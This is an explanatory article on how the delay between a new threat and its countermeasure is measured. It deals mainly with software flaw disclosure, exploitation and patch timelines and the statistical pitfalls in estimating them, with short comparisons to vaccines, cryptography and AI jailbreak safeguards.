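# How long it takes to counter a new threat: measured delays in software, malware, vaccines, cryptography and AI safeguards

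## The dates between a new threat and its remedy

A countermeasure is anything that stops a threat from working, such as a patch for a software flaw, a detection rule for a malicious program, a vaccine, a replacement for a broken encryption method, or a retrained safeguard on an AI model. Most countermeasures come after the threat, and until they do, some people can do harm and others have no defence. Researchers in computer security and public health have spent decades measuring how long that period lasts.

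Researchers' figures for the delay between a threat and its remedy can differ by a factor of ten or more even for the same set of cases, and much of the difference comes from the choice of dates. In software, "time to patch" may be measured from when the company hears of a flaw or from when the public does, and it may end when a fix appears on a website or when most users have installed it.

### The common timeline

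Nearly every case can be described using eight events. The table illustrates them with a fictional example in which a company sells a program for transferring large files, and 10,000 organisations run it. The program contains a flaw, a mistake in the code that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed.

| Event | What happens | Fictional case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The means of attack exists, whether or not anyone knows | 12 January: the flawed version goes on sale |
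| First used | Someone does harm with it | 11 May: an attacker copies one customer's files |
| Noticed | Someone who can act on the threat learns of it | 25 May: the customer reports odd log entries to the company |
| Public | Anyone can read about it (for a software flaw, disclosure) | 1 June |
| Countermeasure exists | Somebody has a remedy, perhaps only in a laboratory | 29 May: a programmer writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw |
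| Tested | The makers have checked that it works and breaks little else | 3 June |
| Distributed | Those at risk can get it | 4 June |
| Most protected | Coverage, the share of those at risk who are actually protected, reaches a stated level | 31 July: 90% of customers have installed the patch |

The order of these dates varies from case to case. Here the programmer had a patch three days before the public knew of the flaw. Availability, the date when those who need a working countermeasure can first get it, is still 4 June, because customers could not install the patch while it was only on the programmer's machine.

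Each pair of dates gives a delay, and the useful ones have names.

| Delay | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent period | Possible | First used | 119 |
| Detection delay | First used | Noticed | 14 |
| Disclosure delay | Noticed | Public | 7 |
| Development time | Noticed | Countermeasure exists | 4 |
| Testing time | Countermeasure exists | Tested | 5 |
| Release delay | Tested | Distributed | 1 |
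| Rollout time | Distributed | Most protected | 57 |
| Response time | Noticed | Distributed | **10** |
| Public wait | Public | Distributed | **3** |
| Time to protection | Public | Most protected | **60** |
| Time to exploit | Public | First used | −21 |

The countermeasure took 3, 10 or 60 days, depending on which dates are compared. The company's press office can truthfully say 3, an auditor who reads the company's email would say 10, and an insurer that has to pay for break-ins would use 60. The negative number in the last row means that the attacker was active three weeks before disclosure.

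The 3-day figure is also the easiest to improve without helping anybody. Had the company kept quiet until 4 June, its public wait would have been zero, and the attacker would still have had the same 24 days before a patch came out. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), a paper on flaws that vendors know about and have not fixed, argues that no regulation covering software vendors takes effect when a vendor merely knows of a flaw. Each takes effect only after a third party observes exploitation, which leaves the length of the disclosure delay to the vendor.

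In real cases, the dates are just as far apart. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 flaws in open-source software. The median time to a patch was 9 days, and the median time to public disclosure was 619 days. The study deliberately selected flaws with at least a year between the earliest trace in a project's records and the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, so 619 days shouldn't be taken as typical. Still, the gap between the medians shows that a short patch time is a poor guide to when users learn that they need the patch.

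Modern programs consist largely of other people's code. When a shared library's developers fix a flaw, every project that uses the library must then adopt the new version, and either step can be delayed. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracked both steps for flaws in Java libraries shared through Maven. For about 82% of the flaws with complete dates, the fixed version came out before the flaw appeared in the national database. But 85.3% of the 1,677 observed adoptions happened after the database entry.

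The adopting projects were not responsible for all of that delay. For the other 18% of flaws, a fixed version became available only between a few days and more than four months after disclosure. The evidence is also incomplete, because the 1,677 adoptions are a small part of the 44,450 pairings of a flaw with an exposed project, and the rest may differ.

### Where the timeline came from

In September 2000, the security writer Bruce Schneier described a "window of exposure" in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. By his definition, the window stays open until a patch exists and the user has installed it. Three months later, in *Windows of Vulnerability*, Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000) compared a similar idea with records of break-ins from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC collects reports of attacks and flaws.

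In their model, a flaw can pass through seven states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Birth, discovery and disclosure always come in that order, while the others can follow in any order or not at all. "Scripting" means somebody packages the attack so that people with little skill can run it. Death comes when the number of systems still open to attack becomes insignificant because administrators have patched them, owners have retired them or attackers have lost interest.

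The model also tracks the state of each computer. A computer is "hardened" when its administrator has installed every security correction, "vulnerable" as soon as one is missing, and "compromised" after a successful attack. These states are more useful than the flaw's life cycle for estimating exposure, because the danger to a computer ends when the correction is installed on it rather than when the vendor releases it.

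Arbaugh and his co-authors then examined the three flaws with the most incidents in CERT/CC's records from 1996 to 1999. One was in phf, a small program that came with popular web servers. Jennifer Myers posted the details on 5 February 1996, and within weeks several organisations had published instructions for correcting it. A ready-made attack script appeared in June. Reported intrusions climbed steeply only in August, six months after the correction, and continued until November 1998. Administrators of BIND, the software that translates internet names into numerical addresses, did better, limiting attackers to about six months of success. In all three cases, a patch existed at least a month before the affected sites reported intrusions.

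Arbaugh and colleagues concluded from this that automation, more than disclosure, sets off the wave of attacks, and that prompt patching would have prevented almost all the reported intrusions. But victims chose whether to report, and the three flaws were the most attacked in the files, so the durations are a poor guide to a typical flaw. The phf case still shows that harm can continue for more than two and a half years after a correction.

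Three cases cannot give a distribution. Frei, May and colleagues (2006), in *Large-Scale Vulnerability Analysis*, went through more than 80,000 security advisories to date the discovery, disclosure, exploit and patch of each flaw. An exploit is a program or sequence of commands that takes advantage of a flaw. The larger comparison followed with Frei, Schatzmann and colleagues (2009), in *Modelling the Security Ecosystem*, which became a book chapter in 2010 and drew on some 27,000 flaws. They set the day of disclosure to zero and counted every other event in days before or after it:

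delay of an event = date of the event − date of disclosure

In data on thousands of flaws, 78% of the exploits existed by the day of disclosure, compared with 43% of the patches. Thirty days later, the shares were 94% and 72%. The share was higher for exploits than for patches at every point within 400 days of disclosure.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012) pointed out in *Before We Knew It* that the two percentages have different bases, since one covers flaws with a known exploit and the other covers flaws with a known patch. There were 9,243 exploit dates and 3,593 patch dates, the latter from seven vendors, and only 743 flaws had both. The 94% is therefore not the chance that a newly published flaw will have an exploit within a month. Public archives also include demonstration code that criminals may never have used and lack some exploits that criminals keep to themselves, so the dates can overstate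 or understate how quickly criminals exploit flaws.

Frei and colleagues also divided a user's risk into phases before disclosure, between disclosure and patch, and after the patch. Users can do little to shorten the wait for a patch, but they largely control when they install it. The last phase therefore has no single end date, and the spread of installation dates differs from one population of users to another.

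Researchers have kept adding terms for these delays. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, compute ten durations from seven dates. By their definitions, the file-transfer flaw has a "time to patch" of 10 days, a "disclosure to patch" of 3 days and an "exploitation to patch" of 24 days. Their "time to exploit" starts at the earliest recorded discovery, report or disclosure, so it is −14 days for this flaw, compared with −21 days when counted from disclosure. They keep these measures separate because results can't be compared if a measure's starting point changes from case to case. Public records often lack some of the dates, and estimating a delay from the remaining ones requires separate statistical methods.

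### What counts as a remedy in each field

The terms zero-day and n-day describe when an attacker exploits a software flaw. A zero-day is a flaw exploited before a fix exists, as happened on 11 May. An n-day is a flaw exploited after its fix or disclosure is public, so an intruder who attacks unpatched customers in late June is using an n-day. Definitions vary, however. Bilge and Dumitras end the zero-day period at disclosure, whether or not a patch exists, so an attacker who first struck on 2 June would count as a zero-day attacker under one definition but not the other.

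A malware signature is a pattern, such as a run of bytes, that antivirus programs use to recognise a known piece of malware (software written to do harm). The signature blocks that malware but does not fix the underlying flaw. Bilge and Dumitras give signatures a separate date from patches on the timeline, whereas Frei and colleagues do not count signatures as patches. If an antivirus firm had shipped a signature for the file-transfer attack on 2 June, some customers would have had a countermeasure after one day, at least until the attacker altered the malware.

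Testing takes up far more of the time for vaccines. A phase 1 trial checks safety and dose in a few dozen volunteers, phase 2 looks at the immune response in hundreds, and phase 3 compares rates of illness between vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, usually of thousands of people. A candidate vaccine can therefore exist for months or years before anyone outside a trial may have it, and the "time to a vaccine" differs greatly depending on whether it is measured to the candidate or to the regulator's approval.

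A cryptographic algorithm is a procedure for encrypting data or proving who sent it. It counts as broken when somebody finds a way to defeat it with far less work than its designers intended. By then a replacement has often existed for years, so most of the delay comes from rolling it out. The new algorithm does not protect messages that were encrypted with the old one and that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

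A jailbreak is an input or method that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Developers can counter one by retraining the model or by adding a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can add a new classifier for every user at once, so the rollout is very short. A company can't impose a new classifier on copies of a model that people have downloaded.

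### Why the day of the remedy is not enough

Suppose half of the file-transfer company's customers have installed the patch by 20 June and 90% by 31 July. A rival firm, also with 10,000 customers, has the same flaw in its product and the same disclosure date. It doesn't release a patch until 11 June, but its program updates itself, so 90% of its customers have the patch by 14 June.

The rival's public wait was much longer, at 10 days against 3, and its customers were worse off for about a week. On 20 June, however, 5,000 of the first company's customers were still open to attack, compared with at most 1,000 of the rival's, and the gap did not close until the end of July. The release date marks when protection can begin, but the number of people an attacker can still reach on a given day depends on coverage.

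CERT/CC's current model includes this distinction. It describes a flaw's situation with a string of letters, in which a capital D means that a fix has been deployed. When the vendor has a fix ready but nobody has deployed it and attacks are under way, CERT/CC's *VFdpxA* page gives the outlook as "Attack Success Likely". If the fix has been deployed and everything else is the same, the *VFDpxA* page gives the outlook as "Attack Success Unlikely".

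A coverage date is meaningful only if its threshold is stated. The time to protection for the file-transfer flaw is 19 days at 50% coverage and 60 days at 90%. In 2015, security researchers at Cambridge used a threshold of 95% in a forecast about a flaw in Android phones, whose fix required updates to both the operating system and the apps. According to their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, they expected 95% of devices to have the fix only in January 2018, give or take 1.23 years.

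The danger depends on the number of people able to attack as well as on coverage. One intruder knew of the file-transfer flaw in May, but thousands of people might have known of it by July, after somebody had published a script. Schneier later described the window of exposure in *Crypto-Gram* (2001) as the area under a graph of danger against time, which is what an exposure estimate calculates. He added that the danger falls but never returns to zero. Users cannot remove some of the remaining danger because, as Frei and colleagues noted, owners cannot patch many embedded control devices, the small computers inside other equipment. If the manufacturer does not update such a device, its exposure window can stay open until somebody takes it out of service.

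## Dating the events and estimating the delay

The file-transfer example came with every date, exact to the day. Real records have gaps, and the dates they do contain often belong to a neighbouring event, such as the day an analyst added the case to a list. Getting from such records to a delay takes six steps:

1. Choose one start event and one end event, and use the same two for every case.
2. Find dated evidence for each event, and keep a note of where it came from.
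3. Record how precise each date is.
4. Keep the cases that have not yet reached the end event.
5. Estimate the whole distribution of delays.
6. Report more than an average: at least the median, the spread, the number of cases and the share still unresolved.

### Choosing the two events

The choice of start event can affect a measured delay more than any later step in the analysis. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) measures how long flaws last in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from the code change that introduced a flaw to the addition of the fix to a particular long-supported version. The median was 1,976 days, about 5.4 years. The same paper reports that kernel developers typically write and merge a patch within hours or days of confirming a security flaw, so for most of those five years, presumably,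 nobody knew the flaw existed. The median is therefore a much better guide to how long kernel flaws go undetected than to how quickly developers respond.

Some of the start dates are also too late. Linus Torvalds moved the Linux kernel's code to Git on 16 April 2005 without importing its full history, so flaws introduced before then appear to begin on that day.

A single project can also define time to exploit in more than one way. The Zero Day Clock is a website that tracks it for flaws with a CVE number (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the standard numbering scheme for known software flaws). Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, noticed that the site's front page counts from the CVE record to confirmed exploitation, while another page counts from public disclosure to the day an exploit becomes available. These are four different dates, and a flaw can be public for years before it gets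 a CVE number. One in the mail program Sendmail became public in 1983, and its number is CVE-1999-0145.

### Finding the dates

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy tried to date the events for every flaw with evidence of exploitation in one copy of Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source tool that gathers public records of flaws. The copy held 3,758 such flaws on 3 November 2026. For each event they took the earliest dated evidence, since an accurate record can't come before the event it describes, and they accepted a record only if it explicitly identified the flaw. These rules can still produce wrong dates, because companies add new flaws to old advisories. One flaw from 2026 appeared in an advisory first published in 2024, which gave it a delay of 744 days from disclosure to patch instead of the correct 21.

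Disclosure dates existed for 98% of the flaws, but dated evidence of a patch existed for only 590 of them (15.7%). None had a public record of when the vendor learned of the flaw, so nobody can calculate vendor response times from this evidence. The other 3,168 flaws may also have fixes, and 821 of them have an undated link labelled as a patch.

Many exploitation dates are available, but most are second-hand. For 2,401 flaws, nearly two thirds, the date is when someone added the flaw to a catalog of exploited flaws. Only 875 dates come from first-hand observation, nearly all by Shadowserver, an organisation that runs honeypots (decoy computers that record attacks on them). Another 343 come from Telegram channel posts sorted by a language model.

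The best-known of these catalogs is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalog, writes in *KEVology* (2026) that CISA lists a flaw only if it has a CVE number, matters to US federal civilian interests, has evidence of exploitation and has a reasonable mitigation. The last requirement complicates measurements of exposure, because CISA leaves out a flaw that attackers are already using until there is a fix or workaround. The listing date can therefore fall close to the patch date, or after it, even when the attacks began much earlier. Office routine also affects the dates, with 33% of additions falling on a Wednesday and 11% on a Friday.

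Catalog maintainers also add old cases in bulk. CISA entered 287 flaws on 3 November 2021, the day its catalog opened. On a single day in June 2026, the Vulnerability-Lookup copy gained 2,523 entries from another catalog. In total, 1,041 of the exploitation dates fall on days when entries were added in bulk, but the attacks had begun earlier, often years earlier.

Of the 590 flaws with both an exploitation date and a patch date, three quarters have at least one date recorded only to the day. If an attack and a patch share a date, the gap could be anything from minus one day to plus one day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count such pairs separately instead of recording the gap as zero. The Zero Day Clock does record these gaps as zero, and Mayoral-Vilches (2026) warns in *Certifying Ghosts* that the Clock's recent median of exactly zero is partly a product of this rounding.

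Epidemiologists have the same trouble with dates of infection. In *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024) advise them to treat every date as a range and not to fill in the midpoint, because that can bias the result. Rounding can account for a large part of an estimated delay of two days, though it hardly matters when the delay is two years.

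Catalogs used to check one another may have the same origin. When Mayoral-Vilches repeated an analysis on the European Union's vulnerability database, 1,628 of its 1,632 exploited flaws were also in CISA's catalog. The two sets used different dating rules, so their agreement shows that the trend holds under both rules, but it is not independent confirmation. Separately assembled sources can differ widely. For 2024, the Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days, and the commercial database VulnDB counted 89. Those figures come from Jericho, who works on VulnDB and so has an interest in the comparison.

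### From 3,758 flaws to 59

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy wanted to know how long attackers had used a flaw before a fix existed. Few of their cases could answer that.

| Flaws | Number |
|---|---|
| With evidence of exploitation | 3,758 |
| Also with dated evidence of a patch | 590 |
| After removing exploitation dates from batch days | 455 |
| After removing same-day pairs whose order is unknown | 366 |
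| Patch evidence comes first | 307 |
| Exploitation evidence comes first | **59** |

In the 59 cases, the patch evidence came a median of 7.6 days later. The middle half of the delays ranged from 3.8 to 22.4 days, and the longest was 489 days.

The figure of about a week is an uncertain estimate of how long attackers typically have, because the dates at both ends may be late. In 50 of the 59 cases the start date is that of a catalog listing, which may come after the first attack and make the gap too short. In 42 cases the patch date is that of Red Hat, which distributes Linux and repackages fixes from other developers, so it may come after the original fix and make the gap too long. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy conclude that the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true exposure. In the five cases with a first-hand observation of an attack, the median was 22.7 days, as one would expect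 if catalog listings come late, though five cases are too few to establish much. In the 307 cases where the patch came first, the median gap of 188 days mostly reflects flaws catalogued long after the fix, so it does not show that users had six months' warning.

Before the 7.6-day figure, a first measurement on 28 October 2026 gave a median of 39.5 days. Tracing the dates back to their sources showed that 2,225 of the 5,620 exploitation dates, or 40%, came from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code. A program that imports records had stored every archive entry as a sighting of real exploitation because its labelling scheme had no label for demonstration code. Relabelling those entries reduced the number of exploited flaws to 3,574, the number "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86, and the median to 10.6 days.

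After three more corrections and a week of new data, the median was 7.6 days. The first correction flagged the batch days and gave priority to honeypot observations. The second rejected the listing dates of 375 of one catalog's 3,302 entries, because the catalog had copied them from the flaws' publication times. Accepting those dates would have raised the count of flaws exploited before disclosure from 69 to 157. The third restored about 3,600 Red Hat advisories that another company's copies had displaced, which moved 49 patch dates earlier.

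The delay was calculated the same way throughout, as the patch date minus the exploitation date. The mistakes could be found because each date was still linked to its source record. No one could have told from the first median alone that two fifths of the study's exploitation dates belonged to a different event.

### Why one average is not enough

Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, looked for public exploit code for 75,807 flaws and found it for 3,164. Among those, the median time until somebody published an exploit was 2 days, and the mean was 91 days.

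Both figures are correct. Five delays of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 449 days would also have a median of 2 days and a mean of 91 (455 / 5). None of the five is close to 91 days, and a defender who counted on having that long would be too late in four of the five cases. The mean is still useful because, unlike the median, it gives the total number of days when multiplied by the number of cases.

A few very long delays are normal in this kind of data. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) reports a median lag of 51 days between the assignment of a CVE number and its publication, a mean of 162 days, and a maximum of just over 17 years.

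Neither of Householder's figures applies to a flaw picked at random, because about 96% of the flaws had no public exploit by the end of the study. Only 4.1% had one within a year. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) cites the same research as showing that 75% of flaws have an exploit within 28 days, but that can only be true of flaws that got an exploit at all.

Estimates of the same delay also vary with the data source. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports a median of 6 days from a flaw's publication to the first exploit on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2023 and 2024, and 1 day in 2025. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy report a median of 610 days from disclosure to the first public exploit. They studied only flaws with evidence of exploitation, took the exploits from Exploit-DB and channel posts, and excluded zero and negative delays from the median. Comparing the 610-day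 and 1-day figures would therefore be a comparison of methods.

Negative delays create a further problem for the mean. Suppose attackers exploit three flaws 60, 40 and 35 days before disclosure, and another three 15, 30 and 60 days after it:

(−60 − 40 − 35 + 15 + 30 + 60) / 6 = −5 days

The attacks fall into two groups, one beginning a median of 40 days before disclosure and the other a median of 30 days after. No attack began within two weeks before or after disclosure, so the mean, which falls shortly before it, does not describe a typical attack.

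Adding a seventh flaw, exploited 40 days before disclosure, lowers the mean to −10 days because early cases now make up a larger share of the total. Neither group's median has changed, and attackers have not become any faster. A negative average, like the one published by the security firm Mandiant, could move solely because the share of early cases changed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy therefore report positive and negative gaps separately. Deleting the negative gaps would be worse than averaging them with the rest, since they are often the cases that matter most. Charniga and colleagues advise keeping genuine negative intervals and fitting a distribution that allows for them.

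### Cases that are still open

Some cases will still be open when the data end, so they have no end date. Statisticians call these cases censored. If a flaw has been open for 40 days, for example, we know only that its delay is at least 40 days. Leaving censored cases out makes the delay look shorter than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to still be open.

In an example with eight cases, five ended after 2, 5, 7, 12 and 30 days. The other three were still open when last observed, at 10, 40 and 90 days. The median of the five resolved cases is 7 days.

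The Kaplan–Meier method uses all eight. It produces a survival curve, the share of cases still unresolved after each length of time. On each day when a case ends, the analyst works out what fraction of the cases still under observation stayed open, and multiplies it by the previous result:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Here n is the number of cases still under observation just before a given day, d is the number that end on that day, and the product includes every such day up to t.

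| Day | Under observation | Ended | Fraction staying open | Share still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 75.0% |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 46.9% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 31.3% |

The number of cases under observation falls by two between day 7 and day 12 because one was resolved on day 7 and another was last observed on day 10. The second case counts as open through day 10 but never as resolved.

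The share still open first falls below half on day 12, so the estimated median is 12 days rather than 7. About 31% of cases are still open after day 30. No other case ends while under observation, so the curve then stays flat and the data aren't enough to estimate when three quarters of cases will be over. The estimate is also rough because there are only eight cases. By the usual formula (Greenwood's), the 31% has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

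The curve doesn't give an ordinary mean either, because it never reaches zero. Jay Jacobs of the Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, made this point in *Why your MTTR is Probably Bogus* (2023) with 1,000 patching cases, 250 of them still open. The closed cases alone had a mean of 70 days. Treating the open cases as closed on the day they were last observed raised the mean to 108 days, which is still too low. An analyst can instead calculate the average time open within a fixed period, which is the area under the curve. For the eight cases, it is 36 days out of the first 90, compared with a mean of 11 days for the five resolved cases.

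Kaplan–Meier assumes that cases lost from view would have closed at the same rate as those still observed. If the case last seen on day 10 was lost because its owner had abandoned the product, it would probably have stayed open for a long time, and the estimated delay will be too short.

Using the method also requires knowing which cases are still open. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy have 3,166 flaws with an exploitation date but no dated patch. Counting all of them as unresolved would make the delay look far too long, since vendors have evidently fixed many of them without leaving a date. The opposite mistake is to discard every case with a missing date. Przymus and colleagues used Kaplan–Meier for the Linux kernel, but excluded about 13,000 of some 45,900 pairings of a flaw with a kernel version because one of the dates was missing. Where the fix date was missing because there was no fix yet, the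 exclusion removed unresolved cases, which Kaplan–Meier is designed to include, and made the median too short.

Some data sets leave out open cases entirely. A catalog of exploited flaws lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so it omits the flaws that attackers will get to next year. Statisticians call this truncation. Kaplan–Meier can't correct for it, because the missing cases aren't in the data to be counted. The effect can be large enough to change policy. Charniga and colleagues cite an estimate from early 2020 that put the mean time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms at 3.49 days, using only people who already had symptoms. Correcting for truncation raised the mean to 4.69 days and the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases from 10 days to 14.

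For software, truncation makes exploitation look faster in recent years. StackHawk (2026), a company that sells security-testing tools, acknowledges that a flaw disclosed this spring and exploited in 2029 can't yet be in the count. This bias can push a mean delay below zero, so StackHawk is wrong to argue that it can only pull a number toward zero. For example, delays of −10, 5 and 60 days have a mean of about 18 days, but if the 60-day case hasn't happened yet, the mean of the other two is −2.5 days. A fairer comparison uses the same follow-up period for every year. It could measure the share of all flaws disclosed in a year that were exploited within 90 days, leaving out any flaw disclosed less than 90 days before the data end.

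### Which way the errors push

The same incorrect date can make one estimated delay too long and another too short, depending on whether it marks the end or the start of each. The table shows the usual direction of the error for two common measures.

| Error | Disclosure to exploitation | Exploitation to patch |
|---|---|---|
| Survivorship: only resolved cases count | Too short | Too short |
| Truncation: slow recent cases are not in the data yet | Too short for recent years | Too short for recent years |
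| Catalog lag: the listing date stands in for the first attack | Too long | Too short |
| Batch import: old cases all get the date of the import | Too long, often by years | Too short, often negative |
| Publication date copied into the listing date | Usually too short | Usually too long |
| A later repackaged fix counts as the first patch | No effect | Too long |
| Changed definition or source | Unknown | Unknown |
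| Early attacks nobody noticed, on a flaw in the data | Too long | Too short |
| Exploited flaws missing from the data altogether | Unknown | Unknown |

Survivorship bias is easy to miss when the list of cases includes only successes. A table of licensed vaccines, for example, leaves out every disease that has no licensed vaccine.

Batch imports make the measured delay too long for old flaws, and truncation makes it too short for new ones, so together they can create a false acceleration or exaggerate a real one. In the EU data that Mayoral-Vilches analysed, the median time from publication to listing fell from 202 days for flaws published in 2021 to 24 days for 2022. CISA's catalog did not open until November 2021, so most of the 2021 flaws could not have had a short delay, however quickly attackers moved. He marks those years as unreliable and bases no conclusion on them.

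A change of definition can lengthen or shorten the measured delay, and usually only someone with access to the individual records can tell which. The mislabelled Exploit-DB entries lengthened one median almost fourfold. Changes in where people publish exploits have a similar effect, even when nobody makes a mistake. Exploit-DB was the main place to share exploits from 2006 to 2010, and GitHub has been since 2018, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*. An analyst who took dates from only one of these sites would record some exploits late and miss others, and the extent of the error would vary from year to year.

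Nobody can correct for attacks that left no trace in any record, though a deliberate search sometimes finds a few that had been missed. Bilge and Dumitras searched past data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure.

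## Software flaws: when attackers exploit them and when vendors fix them

Attackers try to turn a software flaw into a working exploit, while the vendor, or the volunteers who maintain an open-source program, try to write a fix. Attackers sometimes have a head start of months because nobody else knows the flaw exists.

### Attacks before disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras measured that head start using the antivirus company Symantec's records of about 300 million different files that customers had downloaded. They began with publicly known flaws in Windows software. For each flaw, they looked up the antivirus signatures for attacks on it, then the files those signatures had caught, and then the earliest date any of those files had reached a customer's computer. If that date came before disclosure, attackers had used the flaw as a zero-day.

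Nobody had previously known about the early attacks on 11 of the 18 flaws found this way. The attacks had been going on for a mean of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of about eight months. Attackers used 15 of the flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the data. One exception was the flaw used by Conficker, a self-spreading program that infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without anyone detecting it.

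These durations are minimums. The download records began in February 2008, and the earliest files for two of the flaws date from that month, so those attacks may well have started earlier. The method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported, mostly because the malware changed its files from one victim to the next.

After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. Some of that increase may come from how it was measured, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. But the number of different malicious files also grew by a factor of at least 183, which they attribute mainly to criminals copying a proven exploit into other malware. For an ordinary user, a day of exposure is therefore usually much more dangerous after disclosure than before it.

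### What a patch tells an attacker

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the mistake was. The vendor can't protect its customers without giving attackers this clue. An exploit based on the patch will still work on every unpatched machine, and Bilge and Dumitras describe criminals using such exploits in larger attacks on these machines.

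The number of attackers can grow quickly at this point. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before a fix existed, and three more did so after Microsoft released patches in late July, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Fixing a flaw without announcing it isn't clearly better. Sridharkumar and colleagues examined 94 long-delayed flaws and found six that developers had patched before anyone reported them, which suggests silent fixes. These six were publicly disclosed a median of 599 days after the patch. Anyone can see the corrected code of an open-source project, so an attentive attacker could have had more than a year and a half to exploit these flaws while users had no particular reason to update.

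### Four measures of time to exploit

The best-known series on time to exploit comes from Google, which owns the security firm Mandiant. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google's Mandiant* gives a mean of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. Help Net Security gives the 63-day figure for 2018 only, and −1 day for 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the mean for 2025 at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began an average of seven days before the patch was released.

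Three other security companies publish comparable figures. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's KEV catalog. VulnCheck, which keeps its own, larger catalog, measures the share of exploited flaws that were already under attack on or before the day their CVE records appeared. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that share as 23.6% for 2024 and 28.96% for 2025, and its follow-up, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), reports 23.43% for the first half of 2026. Qualys found that exploitation began on average one day before disclosure, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026).

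| Series | Which flaws count | From | To | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Disclosed that year and known to be exploited (138 in 2023) | Patch release | First exploitation | Mean: 63 days (2018–19), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimated) |
| Rapid7 | High or critical severity, published that year, later in the KEV catalog | Publication | KEV listing | Median: 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025). Mean: 61.0, then 28.5 |
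| VulnCheck | Any age, first known exploitation in the period | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of exploitation | On or before publication day: 23.6% (2024), 29.0% (2025), 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Qualys | Flaws with known attacks (52 analysed) | Disclosure | First exploitation | Mean: −1 day |

Google's mean time-to-exploit can fall simply because zero-days, which are exploited before a patch is available, make up a larger share of the total. In *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, 97 of the 138 flaws were zero-days and the other 41 were n-days. If the zero-days averaged −18 days and the n-days 60 days (invented figures that give the published overall mean of 5 days), a rise in the share of zero-days from 70% to 86% would lower the overall mean to −7 days.

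The series still shows that early attacks now weigh more heavily in Google's cases. There may be more of them, they may start earlier, or investigators may have become better at finding them. However, Charrier and Weiner, who did the 2023 analysis, consider their figures conservative because companies rarely publish the date of first exploitation, or give only the month or quarter, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy note.

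Google's 70% for 2023 is far above VulnCheck's 23% to 29%, partly because the two companies count different flaws. Google looks at flaws disclosed in the same year. VulnCheck also includes older ones, such as a 2019 flaw with the first evidence of exploitation in 2025, which are very unlikely to count as exploited by publication day. The flaws that VulnCheck does count as exploited by that day include some that were not zero-days. Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw after the vendor publishes an advisory but before the CVE record comes out.

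Rapid7's figures have the narrowest definition of the four, covering only flaws that score at least 7 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the usual scale of severity. The flaws from 2024 may have been followed for longer than those from 2025. When the report came out in March 2026, every flaw from 2024 had been public for more than 14 months, and some from 2025 for less than three. If the 2024 mean of 61 days covers all 71 exploited flaws that Rapid7 counts for that year and includes late listings, five flaws with delays of 500 days could account for the whole fall, because the other 66 would have a mean of about 28 days.

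The median is much less sensitive to a few late cases, so its fall from 8.5 to 5.0 days is better evidence of a change. The fall could still reflect CISA listing flaws more promptly rather than attackers exploiting them sooner. The catalog is also a small sample of exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy computers, of which CISA had listed only 12.

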